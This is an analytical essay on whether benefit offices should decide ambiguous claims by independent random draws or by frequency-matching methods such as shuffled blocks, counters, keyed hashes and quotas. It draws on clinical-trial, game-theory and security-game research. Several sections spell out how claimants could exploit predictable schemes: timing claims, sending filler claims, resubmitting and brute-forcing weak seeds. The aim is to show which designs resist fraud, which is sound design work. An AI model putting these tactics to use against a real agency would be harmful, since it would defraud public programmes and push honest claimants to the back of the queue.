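Matching the agency's overall total only slightly reduces the random variation in how particular groups are treated. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claimants are single parents, and the office picks exactly 300 of the 1,000 at random for prompt payment. The standard deviation of the share of single parents picked is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 4.6 under independent draws. To give single parents a proportionate share, the office has to make a separate draw for them. It cannot do this for every group, because each claimant belongs to many groups, and most combinations of district, age and family type contain too few claims to match.

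It is debatable whether a group has been wronged if its share is low by chance. Each single parent had the same chance as everyone else, but a low share can still harm a group. If late payments cluster in one small town, its food bank may run out, and residents can't easily tell bad luck from discrimination. The agency has a good reason to make separate draws for groups where such harm is likely, provided that their claims are equally strong, since a wrong quota creates its own errors.

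Websites that rank things, such as holiday flats, have a similar problem. Only one flat can be at the top of the page, where most people look, so one of two equally good flats always gets more attention than it deserves. Computer scientists who work on *fairness of exposure* ask whether each item gets attention in proportion to its merit, and they can apply this test to a series of rankings. If a site puts the two flats in random order for each of 100 visitors, each flat will be on top about 50 times, with a standard deviation of five, whereas alternating them puts each on top exactly 50 times.

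Alternation is easy to defend here because both flats appear in every ranking, and the one that comes second now will be first next time. Most benefit claimants get only one decision, so if the system checks a claimant to make the totals match the intended frequencies, the compensating "pay now" goes to somebody else.

The idea does apply to people who claim repeatedly. Suppose everyone has three ambiguous claims over several years. With independent draws, 34% of them will wait all three times. If their circumstances never change and the office uses a keyed hash with a permanent key, 70% will wait all three times. The office could instead treat each person's own claims as the window and run a separate systematic draw for each person. Only 10% would then wait all three times, and nobody would wait four times in a row. A claimant who has just received a prompt payment would have a lower chance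 of another than a newcomer would, but this depends on her own earlier results instead of a stranger's, and most people would recognise it as taking turns.

Jain and colleagues worry particularly about people who lose every time. They point out that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of automated hiring tools, so one low score could exclude an applicant from many jobs. They add that an early loss can weaken someone's position in later decisions. For example, a family whose benefit arrives late may fall into arrears and have more confusing paperwork when it next claims.

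They measure repeated loss with the *systemic exclusion rate*, the share of people whom every decision-maker turns down. In one simulation, each decision-maker had places for a quarter of the applicants and a slightly inaccurate estimate of how strong each fairness claim was. They compared always choosing the strongest claims with a partial lottery, which gave half the places to the strongest claims and drew lots for the rest among the next strongest. The lottery reduced the expected usefulness of the allocation by 2% and, with more than two decision-makers, cut the exclusion rate by more than 20%.

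They then tested the idea on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Three kinds of statistical model selected the quarter of people who seemed most at risk, and on average only 63.3% of those selected remained unemployed that long. Drawing lots for half the places, among people near the cut-off, lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points. Another version drew lots only among people about whom 11 retrained models disagreed. With one type of model, this version allocated 32% of the places by lot and lowered the share by 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 points when the same number of places were allocated by lot near the cut-off.

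These results show that a lottery can make decisions only slightly worse when the predictions are poor anyway, as they are for ambiguous benefit claims. They are less helpful on whether to link the draws, because Jain and colleagues tested only lotteries that filled a fixed number of places, not ones that decided each person's case by an independent draw.

### Would people accept a draw?

Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, tested attitudes to random choice in three studies with 935 people. In a German laboratory, students earned money by doing a tedious task. Some of them then had to choose between cancelling one person's earnings, cancelling two other people's earnings, and letting a computer pick one of those two options with equal odds. When the decision was hypothetical, 35% chose the random draw and 56% chose to cancel one person's earnings.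 With real money at stake, the figures were 46% and 48%.

The students might have chosen the draw only to avoid making a decision. To test this, Bodenschatz and colleagues asked 72 other students to divide 100 points between the options according to how moral each was. Half gave the most points to the random draw, and 46% gave the most to cancelling one person's earnings. This suggests that many people regard the draw as the right thing to do.

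Two further groups, recruited online in the United States, considered decisions by machines. When a self-driving car had to kill either one pedestrian or two, 31% wanted it to choose at random. When a hospital algorithm could save either a 50-year-old patient with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance, 51% wanted a random choice. The hospital scenario is closer to the benefit office, because neither option is clearly better. The difference in responses suggests that people are more willing to accept a lottery when the options are closely matched, although the two scenarios also differed in other ways.

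The studies tested only single 50/50 draws, so they don't show whether people would accept a 30/70 mix or linked decisions. The participants were also deciding what should happen to others. Bodenschatz and colleagues offer only an anecdote about the views of people who lose, in which patients who did not get the Covid drug remdesivir through a lottery at Pennsylvania hospitals still supported the system.

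Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared people with eight language models on a harder choice. Each had to give a single kidney to one of two patients, who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Over 14 such pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.3% of each model's answers. Part of this gap may reflect disagreement between people rather than individuals wanting to leave the choice to chance.

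The second part of the comparison is more relevant because it added the option of flipping a coin. People chose the coin much more often than any of the models did. The models rarely chose this option even when Dickerson and colleagues reworded it, for instance as "Both patients deserve the kidney". Further training on a small sample of human answers made some models more willing to be undecided, but mostly about pairs where people were not undecided. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. An agency using models like these could not rely on them to identify which claims call for a draw, so it would have to set the conditions itself.

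## What can an observer predict, and how can that be exploited?

A manager wants to predict how many checks the system will order this week, while a dishonest claimant wants to predict what it will do with the next claim. Independent draws leave both with some uncertainty. Frequency matching makes the weekly total easier to predict, but because it makes later decisions depend on earlier ones, it also helps the claimant predict the next decision.

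Shannon entropy measures how much uncertainty each method leaves an observer. It is the average of log₂(1/probability) over all the patterns a method can produce, and is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. Ten independent 30/70 draws have 8.8 bits, a shuffled block of ten has 6.9 bits (120 equally likely patterns), a systematic draw has 3.3 bits (ten patterns), and a running counter has zero. The methods that stay closest to the target from one claim to the next therefore leave the least uncertainty.

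### How often can someone guess the next decision?

An observer's best strategy against independent draws is to guess "check first" every time, which is right for 70% of claims. Watching earlier decisions doesn't improve on this. If the system uses a running counter instead, an observer who knows the rule and the count can predict every decision.

A shuffled block is harder to analyse. *Guessing about Guessing* (2020) notes that a player who sees each card after it is drawn should always guess the type with the most copies left. *On Card guessing with two types of cards* (2023) divides the correct guesses into those that were certain, those that were more likely than not, and those that were luck because equal numbers of both types remained. Counting the lucky guesses separately makes the score easy to find. The block starts with four more "check first" cards than "pay now" cards and ends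 with none of either. While there is a gap between the two types, each correct guess narrows it by one and each wrong guess widens it by one. At a tie, any card drawn opens a gap of one. For the gap to go from four to zero in ten draws, exactly seven guesses must narrow it. So the guesser gets seven right in every block, plus, on average, half of the guesses made at a tie. There are 0.93 ties per block on average, which brings the average score to 7.47 out of ten, or 74.7%.

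This is only 4.7 points better than guessing against independent draws, but the guesser can be certain about an average of 2.1 claims in every ten, because one type of card has already run out. A block of 100 reduces the best guesser's score to 70.7% but allows larger errors partway through.

A systematic draw is much easier to predict. If the system draws a new starting number for every ten claims, the best guesser is right 87% of the time. If it keeps the same starting number, an observer can identify which of the ten patterns is in use after seeing nine decisions in a row, and can then predict every later decision with certainty. The correcting coin (with *k* = 0.1) hardly helps a guesser, who is right at best about 70.2% of the time, because "check first" nearly always remains the more likely option.

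### How do clinical trials deal with guessing?

Doctors who recruit patients for a trial may also want to predict which treatment the next patient will get. *The impact of selection bias in randomized multi-arm parallel group clinical trials* describes a model, proposed by David Blackwell and J. L. Hodges in 1957, in which an investigator favours, consciously or not, one of two equally good treatments. When he expects the next patient to get his favourite, he can recruit someone who is likely to do well, which makes the treatment look better than it is. Blackwell and Hodges measured this risk of bias by the investigator's expected number of correct guesses.

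Suppose a trial assigns two treatments equally, using shuffled blocks of four, and the investigator always guesses the treatment that has come up less often in the current block. His first guess is right half the time. His second is right two times in three, because two of the three remaining places belong to the other treatment. His third is certain to be right if the first two patients got the same treatment, which happens in a third of blocks, and has an even chance otherwise, so it is also right two times in three. His fourth is always right. On average, 70.8% of his guesses are right, compared with 50% for independent coin tosses. *Risk of selection bias in randomised trials* gives the same result in another form, in which a recruiter guesses correctly 83% of the time when one treatment is one patient ahead, and always when it is two ahead.

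*Does randomization matter in rare disease clinical trials* discusses a trial of ataluren, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, that assigned 220 patients in 55 blocks of four. An investigator who knew every earlier assignment could have expected to guess about 156 assignments correctly, compared with 110 by guessing at random. Patients who did not receive ataluren got a placebo, which should have hidden the earlier assignments, but placebos do not always do so. According to *A methodological assessment of randomization integrity in alteplase for acute ischemic stroke*, side effects such as bleeding can reveal which patients received alteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Alteplase also froths during preparation, and two of the main trials did not report how their placebo imitated this. A benefit office would find it even harder to hide its past decisions, because every claimant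 learns whether they were paid.

The usual remedy is to vary the block length. Efird (2010), in *Blocked Randomization with Randomly Selected Block Sizes*, provides a program that picks lengths of 4, 8 or 12 at random. An investigator who sees two patients in a row get the same treatment can then not be sure which treatment the third will get. But Efird adds that random lengths help only against guesses that would otherwise be certain, not against those that are likely to be right.

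Assignments remain predictable when block lengths vary. The two treatments are level at the end of every block, whatever its length, so an investigator can always guess the one with fewer patients so far without knowing where the blocks end. This guess is right 70.8% of the time with blocks of 4, 66.6% with blocks of 8 and 64.3% with blocks of 12. If all three lengths are equally common, the average is 66.2%, which is lower than 70.8% only because some of the blocks are longer. *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* (Berger, Bour and colleagues, 2021) also describes variable blocks as quite predictable.

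Berger and colleagues prefer methods that limit the imbalance without forcing it back to zero. In the *big stick design*, the researcher tosses a fair coin for each patient until one treatment is, say, two ahead, and then has to give the next patient the other treatment. With this limit, the best guesser is right 62.5% of the time in a long trial. Requiring exact balance in every block of four makes the treatments easier to guess. Blackwell and Hodges proved that the best guesser is then right at least 68.75% of the time on average, whatever method the researcher uses. The researcher can keep the average at that minimum by tossing a coin until one treatment has its two patients and giving the other treatment to everyone left in the block. This pattern has slightly less entropy than a shuffled block but is slightly harder to guess, so entropy is only a rough guide to what an opponent can predict.

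These results apply to the benefit office to the extent that someone can choose which claim goes next, as a caseworker can by reordering the forms or a claimant can by choosing when to apply. Efird also points out that random block lengths are unnecessary if the researcher assigns a whole block of patients at once, because this eliminates the selection bias. A benefit office that decides its claims in a daily batch gets the same protection.

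### What is a correct guess worth to an opponent?

*Matching pennies* is a simple zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Two players each show heads or tails, and the guesser wins £1 if the coins match and loses £1 if they don't. If the other player tosses a fair coin in every round, the guesser's average winnings are zero whatever she does. If the other player instead uses shuffled blocks of two heads and two tails, heads still appears exactly half the time, but the guesser now faces the same problem as the investigator with blocks of four. On average she is right 2.83 times and wrong 1.17 times per block, so she wins £1.67 per block, or about 42p a round.

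Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, prove a general lower bound on this loss. If a player needs *n* random bits for *n* rounds but has fewer than (1 − γ)*n*, an opponent with unlimited computing power can win at least γ per round on average. The opponent lists every sequence the player might produce, eliminates those that don't fit the game so far, and predicts the next move that most of the remaining sequences share. If a share *q* of them agree on that move, she expects to win 2*q* − 1. Seeing the player's actual move also gives her information about the sequence, and her expected winnings plus the expected information in bits are at least 1 in every round. Because the player has fewer than (1 − γ)*n* bits to reveal over the *n* rounds, her expected winnings must total at least γ*n*.

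A block of four has six possible patterns, which gives it 2.58 bits of randomness, 35% less than the 4 bits in four independent even draws. That shortfall implies a loss of at least 35p a round, not far below the actual 42p.

A system that matches the right frequencies over time can therefore still be exploited. In *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) prove that if two players of a repeated zero-sum game are in equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy, they must play single-round equilibrium odds after every history that can occur. Otherwise, one player could wait for a history after which the other's odds were wrong, exploit them once, and play safe from then on. If 30/70 is the only mix that an opponent can't exploit, each claim must have a 30% chance of "pay now" whatever was decided on earlier claims, which requires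 independent draws rather than linked choices.

Suppose a false claim to the benefit office brings the claimant £700 if the system pays immediately and a £300 fine if it checks first. If the system has a 30% chance of paying immediately, his expected gain is 0.3 × £700 − 0.7 × £300 = £0, so cheating gains him nothing on average. An agency might choose a target mix of 30% immediate payments and 70% checks for this reason.

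If the system deals from a shuffled block, the claimant can watch the decisions and apply only when more than 30% of the remaining cards are "pay now". After two checks at the start of a block, for instance, three of the eight remaining cards are "pay now", and a false claim is worth £75 on average. If the only card left is "pay now", a false claim is worth £700. The table shows what he can expect for every ten claims the office handles if he sees all the decisions and can take any place in the queue.

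| Method | Best guesser's success | Expected gain from false claims, per ten claims handled |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 70% | £0 |
| Correcting coin (*k* = 0.1) | 70.2% | £410 |
| Shuffled block of ten | 74.7% | £725 |
| Systematic draw, new start every ten claims | 87% | £1,560 |
| Running counter | 100% | £2,100 |

The correcting coin looks almost as safe as independent draws if we count correct guesses, but it loses more than half as much money as the shuffled block. A claimant can profit without predicting the next decision if he knows when his chance is better than 30%, and with the correcting coin it is better than 30% about half the time. An agency that tests its system by measuring how often someone can guess the next decision could therefore miss most of the danger.

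However, most claimants are honest, and prompt payment helps them more than it costs the agency, so the benefit office is not playing a purely zero-sum game. Hubáček and colleagues also show that in some games that are not zero-sum, a fixed amount of randomness is enough for any number of rounds. This holds if every player can do better in some equilibrium than the worst that the others could force on them, because the players can then threaten to punish anyone who deviates. An agency can threaten a repeat offender with prosecution, but the threat is weak against someone who files one false claim under a borrowed name. The figures in the table assume an unusually well-informed opponent, so they are upper limits on what false claims can gain. Actual losses would depend on how many people were watching and how much they could see.

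### What can one observed decision reveal about another?

Security planners face a related problem when they divide a few guards among many places. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which two rangers protect four areas of a park in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. Each area has a target probability of being guarded in each period, ranging from 30% to 70% in the published figure.

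The planners can achieve them all by choosing at random among three fixed patrol plans. But suppose a poacher watches just one area in the morning. If a ranger is there, the third plan must be in use, which leaves two particular areas empty in the afternoon. If no ranger is there, one of the other two plans is in use, and both leave the bottom-left area empty in the afternoon. The poacher can therefore always find an unguarded area after one observation, even though every area had at least a 30% chance of a ranger when the day began.

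Xu and colleagues call this problem the *curse of correlation* and prove that planners cannot avoid it entirely. When a fixed number of rangers are always on duty, a ranger in one place leaves fewer for the others, so observing one place always reveals something about the rest. They propose keeping the coverage probabilities unchanged and choosing the mixture of plans with the highest entropy. This spreads the choice as widely as possible across plans, so one observation rules out relatively few of them.

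The same reasoning applies to the matching methods. If the office has to pay exactly three of every ten claims and give each a 30% chance, a shuffled block has the highest entropy of any method. A systematic draw has lower entropy, more like the three patrol plans. If the total doesn't have to be exact, independent draws have the highest entropy.

Xu and colleagues compared the maximum-entropy method with the conventional one, which finds an optimal strategy from a small number of plans. They used simulated zero-sum games and averaged each result over 20 randomly generated games. In most games, the attacker could watch two random targets in the first period and attack one in the last. The conventional method did worse in every experiment. In one set of games with nine areas and nine periods, the attacker could watch up to six areas at the start. The maximum-entropy method kept his gain close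 to what it would have been if he had watched nothing, while the conventional method did worse as he watched more. The maximum-entropy patrols also became harder to exploit as the number of periods grew, because a ranger's first position revealed less about the last one.

The number of plans in use helps explain the difference. In games about assigning air marshals to 100 flights, the conventional method used 53 plans on average. A faster approximation to maximum entropy used 2,199. The full maximum-entropy method produced 99,997 different plans in 100,000 draws, so an attacker would almost never see the same plan twice.

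A planner who knows exactly what the attacker can see should be able to do better still. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two guards and four targets, one of which the attacker can observe. The defender's expected score is 0 if nothing leaks. With the leak, one mixture of guard positions lowers the score to −4/3, while another with the same coverage probabilities lowers it to −8/9. The best possible score with the leak is −1/3, which requires the defender to change the coverage probabilities and always guard the target the attacker is watching.

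Such a tailored plan depends on good information about the attacker. In the 2018 experiments, an exact method designed for one leaking target beat the maximum-entropy method only when the planner knew which target was leaking. It did worse when the planner was mistaken, or when the attacker had spread a false rumour about a leak. The exact method also became too slow at about 25 to 30 targets, while the maximum-entropy method handled 300 within two minutes.

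These results come from simulations, so they don't show how real poachers or claimants behave. But the logic applies to any agency that divides a fixed number of checks between places. Suppose an agency sends its 70 daily checks to ten district offices by picking one of three standard rosters. A claimant who hears about one district's morning decisions may be able to work out where there will be no checks that afternoon, even though every district gets the right share of checks over the year.

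### How can people influence their own result?

A claimant can also submit the same claim repeatedly. With independent draws, each attempt has a 30% chance of "pay now", so someone who makes five attempts has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting it at least once. With ten attempts, the chance is 97%. Recording the first answer prevents this only if the office recognises the later attempts as the same claim.

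Repeated requests work even better if the system matches frequencies, and a claimant doesn't need to understand the method to benefit. Five attempts within one shuffled block of ten produce at least one payment 92% of the time, and eight always do because the block contains only seven "check first" cards. With a running counter or a systematic draw, there are never more than three checks between payments, so four consecutive attempts are always enough.

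If he does understand it, he can time his most valuable claim. With a counter, he sends small or meaningless *filler claims* until a payment is due and then sends the valuable one. He needs at most three fillers and 1.2 on average if no one else applies in between. The counter treats a £10 claim and a £1,000 claim alike, so he can get the small ones checked and the large one paid.

He can also take prompt payments away from other people. Suppose he sends a claim whenever the counter is due to give a prompt payment, before anyone else can apply. Of every ten claims, three will be his, and the system will pay them all now. The other seven will come from honest claimants, who will all have to wait. An auditor who looks only at the totals will find exactly a 30/70 split. With independent draws, his three claims would receive 0.9 prompt payments on average, and the other seven would receive 2.1.

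An observer has to wait longer for a good moment in a shuffled block. Three blocks in ten end with a "pay now" card, and an observer who has seen a block's first nine decisions knows whether it is one of them. If he can wait as long as he likes, he will get a guaranteed payment after about three blocks on average, which takes less than a day in an office with 100 ambiguous claims a day.

However, a claimant who has to apply exactly once before the current block ends gains nothing by watching. Suppose he waits until the remaining cards look favourable and takes the last place if they never do. At any moment, the next card in a shuffled pack is exactly as likely to be "pay now" as the last card. His chance is therefore 30%, the same as the last card's, whatever rule he uses to decide when to apply. The observer in the table did better because he could apply several times in a good block and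 not at all in a bad one. Deadlines can therefore protect a shuffled block if each block covers the whole period before the deadline and each person can claim only once.

Staff can also change the order of cases. *Controlling for selection bias*, a chapter on testing therapies, describes a researcher who assigns patients by their place on a list. She notices that the next person due for the therapy has especially severe difficulties, and she may be tempted to move him to a different place on the list so that he joins the comparison group, which would bias the result without her falsifying anything.

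### Which defences work?

The simplest defence is to keep the system's state secret. James Lind Library's *randomization for concealment* argues that random assignment in medical trials is not enough, because doctors must also not know the next assignment or have a successful strategy for guessing it. An agency can hide its counter and its list of past decisions, but it cannot stop claimants from comparing the decisions they received.

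Secrecy works well for a busy counter if the claimant sees only his own results. Suppose that an unknown number of other claims, ten on average, arrive independently between two of his. Knowing the first result then changes his chance of prompt payment on the second claim by less than 0.2 percentage points, even if he knows exactly how the counter works. But he can predict more if he applies at night when no one else does, or sends four claims in quick succession. Numbering claims consecutively would also help him, because he could work out from his reference numbers how many claims had come in between.

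If each claimant has a separate counter, a fraudster's fillers cannot use up anyone else's payments. But his own counter becomes easier for him to predict, because other people's claims no longer advance it. After each payment, he can send two trivial claims and then the important one. To prevent this, the agency would have to count only claims it had verified, or make fillers costly.

*Selecting a randomization method for a multi-center clinical trial* reports simulations of trials with several hospitals. When each hospital used small blocks, 68% of guesses about the next assignment were correct. The big stick design at each hospital reduced this to 60%. Using one sequence for the whole trial reduced it to about 50%, the same as independent draws, probably because staff at one hospital see only a few of the assignments in a shared sequence. An agency that sets up a counter for every district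 in order to treat districts equally will therefore make each counter easier to exploit than a single shared counter, especially in small districts.

A keyed hash has no counter that a claimant could push forward. Its numbers are fixed in advance, but someone without the key cannot calculate them. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines a fixed sequence as random for an observer if no calculation within the observer's computing limits can select in advance a set of items whose average differs from the expected one. Remote digits of π are a standard example, because they are fixed but no known method predicts them with little computation. For the benefit office, the test is whether a claimant can pick out claims with a better than 30% chance of prompt payment.

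The game theory results give some support to this approach. Budinich and Fortnow show that players with realistic limits on computing power can make do with a short random key if and only if *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most cryptography assumes that they do, though nobody has proved it. The key must still be long enough that an observer can't try every possible value. If a system uses a known generator with a 32-bit starting value, an observer can list all 4.3 billion possibilities, keep those that fit the decisions so far, and predict the next decision by majority vote among them. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining possibilities, so the observer can make at most 32 mistakes, and about 40 decisions will usually identify the right value. A secret 128-bit key has far too many possible values for such a search.

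The function also has to be secret. If the office used a public hash or a simple rule based on the date of birth, a claimant could test different versions of his form at home and send only one that he knew would succeed. With a secret key, he has to send a version to the office to learn whether it succeeds.

But a keyed hash of the claim's features has a weakness that independent draws lack. It gives honest flatmates the same answer because it treats identical claims identically, so a fraudster who finds a version that the system pays promptly can reuse it until the key changes. Suppose a gang looks for such a version under the £700 and £300 terms above. On average, it will have 2.3 claims checked before the first success and pay £700 in fines. The first payment of £700 covers that average loss, and every copy then earns another £700.

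Changing the key often limits the number of copies but makes decisions less consistent between periods. The agency could instead hash the claimant's verified identity together with the benefit period. Rewording the form would then have no effect, and a copied form would be no more likely to succeed than any other, though otherwise identical claimants would no longer always get the same answer. The remaining danger is that an insider could steal the key and predict every decision. If the system instead generated a random number only when it decided a claim, there would be nothing to steal beforehand.

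## Should shares be spread by chance or by what is at stake?

So far, the ambiguous claims have been alike in every way relevant to the decision. If they differ, a random choice ignores information the system could use. The best argument for linking decisions is that the system could then compare ten claims at a time, make its three prompt payments where waiting would do the most harm, and use its seven checks where they would protect the most money.

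Suppose a caseworker scores ten claims on both counts, and each row of scores adds up to 50.

| Claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship avoided by paying now | 2 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Public money protected by checking first | 6 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 8 |

If the system chooses at random, with either independent draws or a shuffled block, it avoids 15 points of hardship on average (30% of 50) and protects 35 points of public money (70% of 50). If it pays claims 2, 5 and 8 now, it avoids 27 points of hardship and protects 41 points of public money, still with three prompt payments and seven checks. A shuffled block has a 1 in 120 chance of picking these three claims.

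Both totals rise, so the office can tell this is an improvement without deciding how much money is worth a point of hardship. Claims 2, 5 and 8 have the highest hardship scores after the money scores are subtracted, and they would still be the top three if each money point counted up to seven times as much.

The gain depends on different claims scoring high for hardship and for money. A large claim may score high on both, because the claimant needs the money and the public could lose it. If the money scores were the same as the hardship scores, paying the three neediest claimants would avoid 27 points of hardship but protect only 23 points of money. The sum would be 50 whichever claims the system paid, so choosing by stakes could help one objective only by harming the other.

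Even when there is a gain, the office can get most of it without linking its decisions. It could use past records to set a threshold that 30% of claims exceed, and pay every claim above it. The number of prompt payments would vary as much as it does with independent draws, but identical claims would always get the same answer. If the difference between the two scores follows a normal distribution, the threshold's average gain over random choice is about 9% larger than the gain from paying exactly the best three in every ten, because the office can pay five claims in a bad week and one in a quiet week. Linking is more useful if the office has a fixed number of staff, or if the people who report the stakes have a reason to exaggerate.

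### How can a quota make people honest?

Suppose a welfare officer wants claimants paid quickly and tells the system which claims are urgent. If the system treats each claim separately, she can call every claim urgent. Jackson and Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005; published in *Econometrica* in 2007) shows how to remove most of the incentive to exaggerate without using money.

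The extended version, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004), gives an example in which two people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each may favour either side, strongly or weakly, and all four possibilities are equally likely. When they disagree, the one who cares more should win. But both will say they care "a lot" if asked, so the best available method is to vote and toss a coin if they disagree. When they disagree and one cares more than the other, the coin picks the wrong side half the time.

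Now suppose they face two such questions, and each person must say which matters more to them. Someone who cares strongly about one and weakly about the other has a good reason to tell the truth, because naming the other would waste their influence. Someone who cares equally about both picks one at random. In cases where the coin toss could lead to an error, this cuts the chance of one from a half to a quarter.

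The general method extends this to any number of problems. Each person reports their preferences on all of them, and each kind of preference has to appear in the reports as often as it does in the known distribution. If urgent claims usually make up 30% of the total, the officer has to mark exactly 30 in every 100 as urgent. The system then applies its intended rule as if every report were true. To mark a less urgent claim, the officer has to leave out a more urgent one, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

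This works for two reasons. With many problems, the actual frequencies will probably be close to the expected ones, so the quota rarely forces anyone to lie. And if the intended rule is efficient, nobody can gain on average by swapping two truthful reports. A rule is efficient here if no other rule would make someone better off on average without making someone else worse off, judged before people know their own preferences. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that people who are as truthful as the quota allows get close to the intended average result, whatever the others do. What groups can gain by colluding also shrinks towards zero as the number of problems grows.

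The original paper got one detail of the theorem wrong when it claimed that there is always an equilibrium in which people tell as few lies as the quota allows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions”*, show that this can fail when there are three or more kinds of preference. For example, suppose an officer must label one claim "pay now", one "routine check" and one "full investigation", but two of the three claims deserve prompt payment and the third needs a routine check. She could tell only one lie by sending one of the deserving claimants to a full investigation. If that would be very harmful, she will prefer to give that claimant the routine check and send the third claim to the investigation, which takes two lies.

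The corrected limit on the number of lies is the old limit multiplied by one less than the number of kinds of preference. It is unchanged when there are two kinds, such as urgent and not urgent. The share of lies still falls to zero as the number of problems grows, so the main theorem still holds.

### How many decisions does a quota get wrong?

An office has a finite number of claims and may not know how many are urgent. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, calculate how much this matters. Their main example is a doctor who tends to overprescribe painkillers and must keep to a quota. With 100 patients and a particular quota, the expected number who receive the wrong medication is at most five.

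With one decision-maker and two kinds of case, the number of errors is the gap between the quota and the actual number of urgent claims. If the quota allows 30 prompt payments and 33 claims are urgent, three urgent claimants have to wait and everyone else gets the right decision. If the quota matches the long-run share of urgent claims, the average gap can't exceed the standard deviation of the number of urgent claims. That is at most 1/(2√*K*) of *K* cases, or 5% for 100 cases. The table gives the average number of errors when 30% of claims are urgent in the long run.

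| Claims | Quota of 30%, officer knows which are urgent | Upper limit for any long-run share | Random choice at 30/70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 5 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 37 | 50 | 4,200 |

The large advantage over random choice comes entirely from the officer's knowledge of which claims are urgent.

Ball and Kattwinkel's version still allows for chance, because people may divide their quota among several cases as probabilities. If four out of ten claims are urgent and the quota is three, the officer can give each of the four a 75% chance of prompt payment. If only two are urgent, she can guarantee prompt payment for both and give each of the other eight a one-in-eight chance. A quota therefore lets her put claims with more at stake first and choose by lot among claims with equal stakes.

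A quota that doesn't match the true long-run share causes errors that more cases won't remove. If 30% of patients need a painkiller and the quota allows 29%, about 1% of patients will go without one they need, however many patients the doctor has. Random variation adds less than a percentage point once there are more than 2,500 patients. This fits Ball and Kattwinkel's figure of fewer than 2% wrong prescriptions for a doctor with many patients and a quota one point too low. But if a recession raised the share of urgent claims from 30% to 45% and the agency kept its quota at 30%, 15 in every 100 claimants would wait when they should have been paid.

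Allowing a range, say between 25% and 45%, would not solve this, because an officer who favours prompt payment would use the upper limit. If the agency instead estimated the share from her reports on a sample of claims whose outcomes did not depend on those reports, she would exaggerate in the sample to get a larger quota for the rest. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that no method of linking decisions without payments can achieve the intended result for a whole range of possible shares, unless the intended rule already gives the decision-maker what she wants. The agency therefore needs a good independent estimate before it sets a quota.

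These figures also rely on several other assumptions:

- The cases are independent of each other, and the doctor knows all of them before making any decision.
- There are only two kinds of patient. With three kinds, the limit for 100 patients rises from 5 to about 14.
- The doctor would rather give the drug to patients who need it than to patients who don't.

The last assumption is easy to overlook. Ball and Kattwinkel give an example in which one person knows how much a public project would help or harm her and someone else. The efficient rule and the rule that she would choose for her own benefit both approve two-thirds of projects, so she can meet the quota exactly and still make the wrong decision in two cases out of nine. A caseworker who wants an easy day could similarly meet his 30% quota by paying the simplest claims instead of the most urgent ones.

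### Does an equal share of cases mean an equal share of influence?

A system can also follow the target mix exactly and still do very little for one objective. If it promptly pays claims 1, 3 and 6 in the example, it avoids only 5 points of hardship, compared with 27 for claims 2, 5 and 8. Both choices count as 30% in an audit of the totals. An agency that wants each objective's influence to match its weight therefore needs to measure something other than the number of decisions.

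One approach gives each objective a budget of votes. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tried this with AI agents whose designers were unsure which moral theory was right. They trained a separate voting agent for each theory and gave each one the same budget. Votes an agent used were gone for the rest of the episode. The system multiplied each agent's votes by the designers' credence in its theory and took the action with the highest total.

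They tested this in small simulated worlds, where a runaway trolley would hit several people unless the system diverted it towards one. With only one decision, each voting agent spent its whole budget, so the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. With two decisions, agents that did not know how many people the second would involve saved votes for it if the first involved few. Linking the decisions therefore made the agents' spending depend partly on the stakes. The worlds were simple, the methods were early and training was often unstable, but the results show that trained agents can learn to exaggerate, just as an official might.

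Ecoffet and Lehman also tried *variance voting*, which rescales each theory's actual preferences so that no theory gains influence merely by using larger numbers. This method responded to the stakes even in a single decision, but adding an option that neither theory would choose could change which of the other options won.

They also object to drawing a theory at random for every decision, as the sortition model does. Suppose a theory with 0.1% credence favours shutting down the internet for ever. If the system makes a fresh draw at each step, it has a 63% chance of shutting down the internet within 1,000 steps, and that chance approaches certainty as the steps continue. Frequency matching would be no better, because the theory would be guaranteed one choice in every thousand. Drawing once and keeping the result would reduce the risk for one system, but many teams would deploy systems, and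 each system would make its own draw. A target mix is therefore safe only if the agency has first excluded options that would be disastrous even once.

Random choice between theories can also miss a good compromise. In another of their examples, each of two theories gives 100 points to the action it rates highest, none to the action the other rates highest, and 99 to a third action. Picking a theory at random never leads to the third action. At the benefit office, a similar compromise might be to pay half the money now and check before paying the rest. The agency should consider this option before it divides claims between two extremes.

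Voting researchers study a similar problem with people in place of theories. In *perpetual voting*, which Lackner introduced in 2020, a group makes a series of decisions, knowing past results but not future choices. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) describes the main aim as representing all voters, including minorities, proportionally over the long term.

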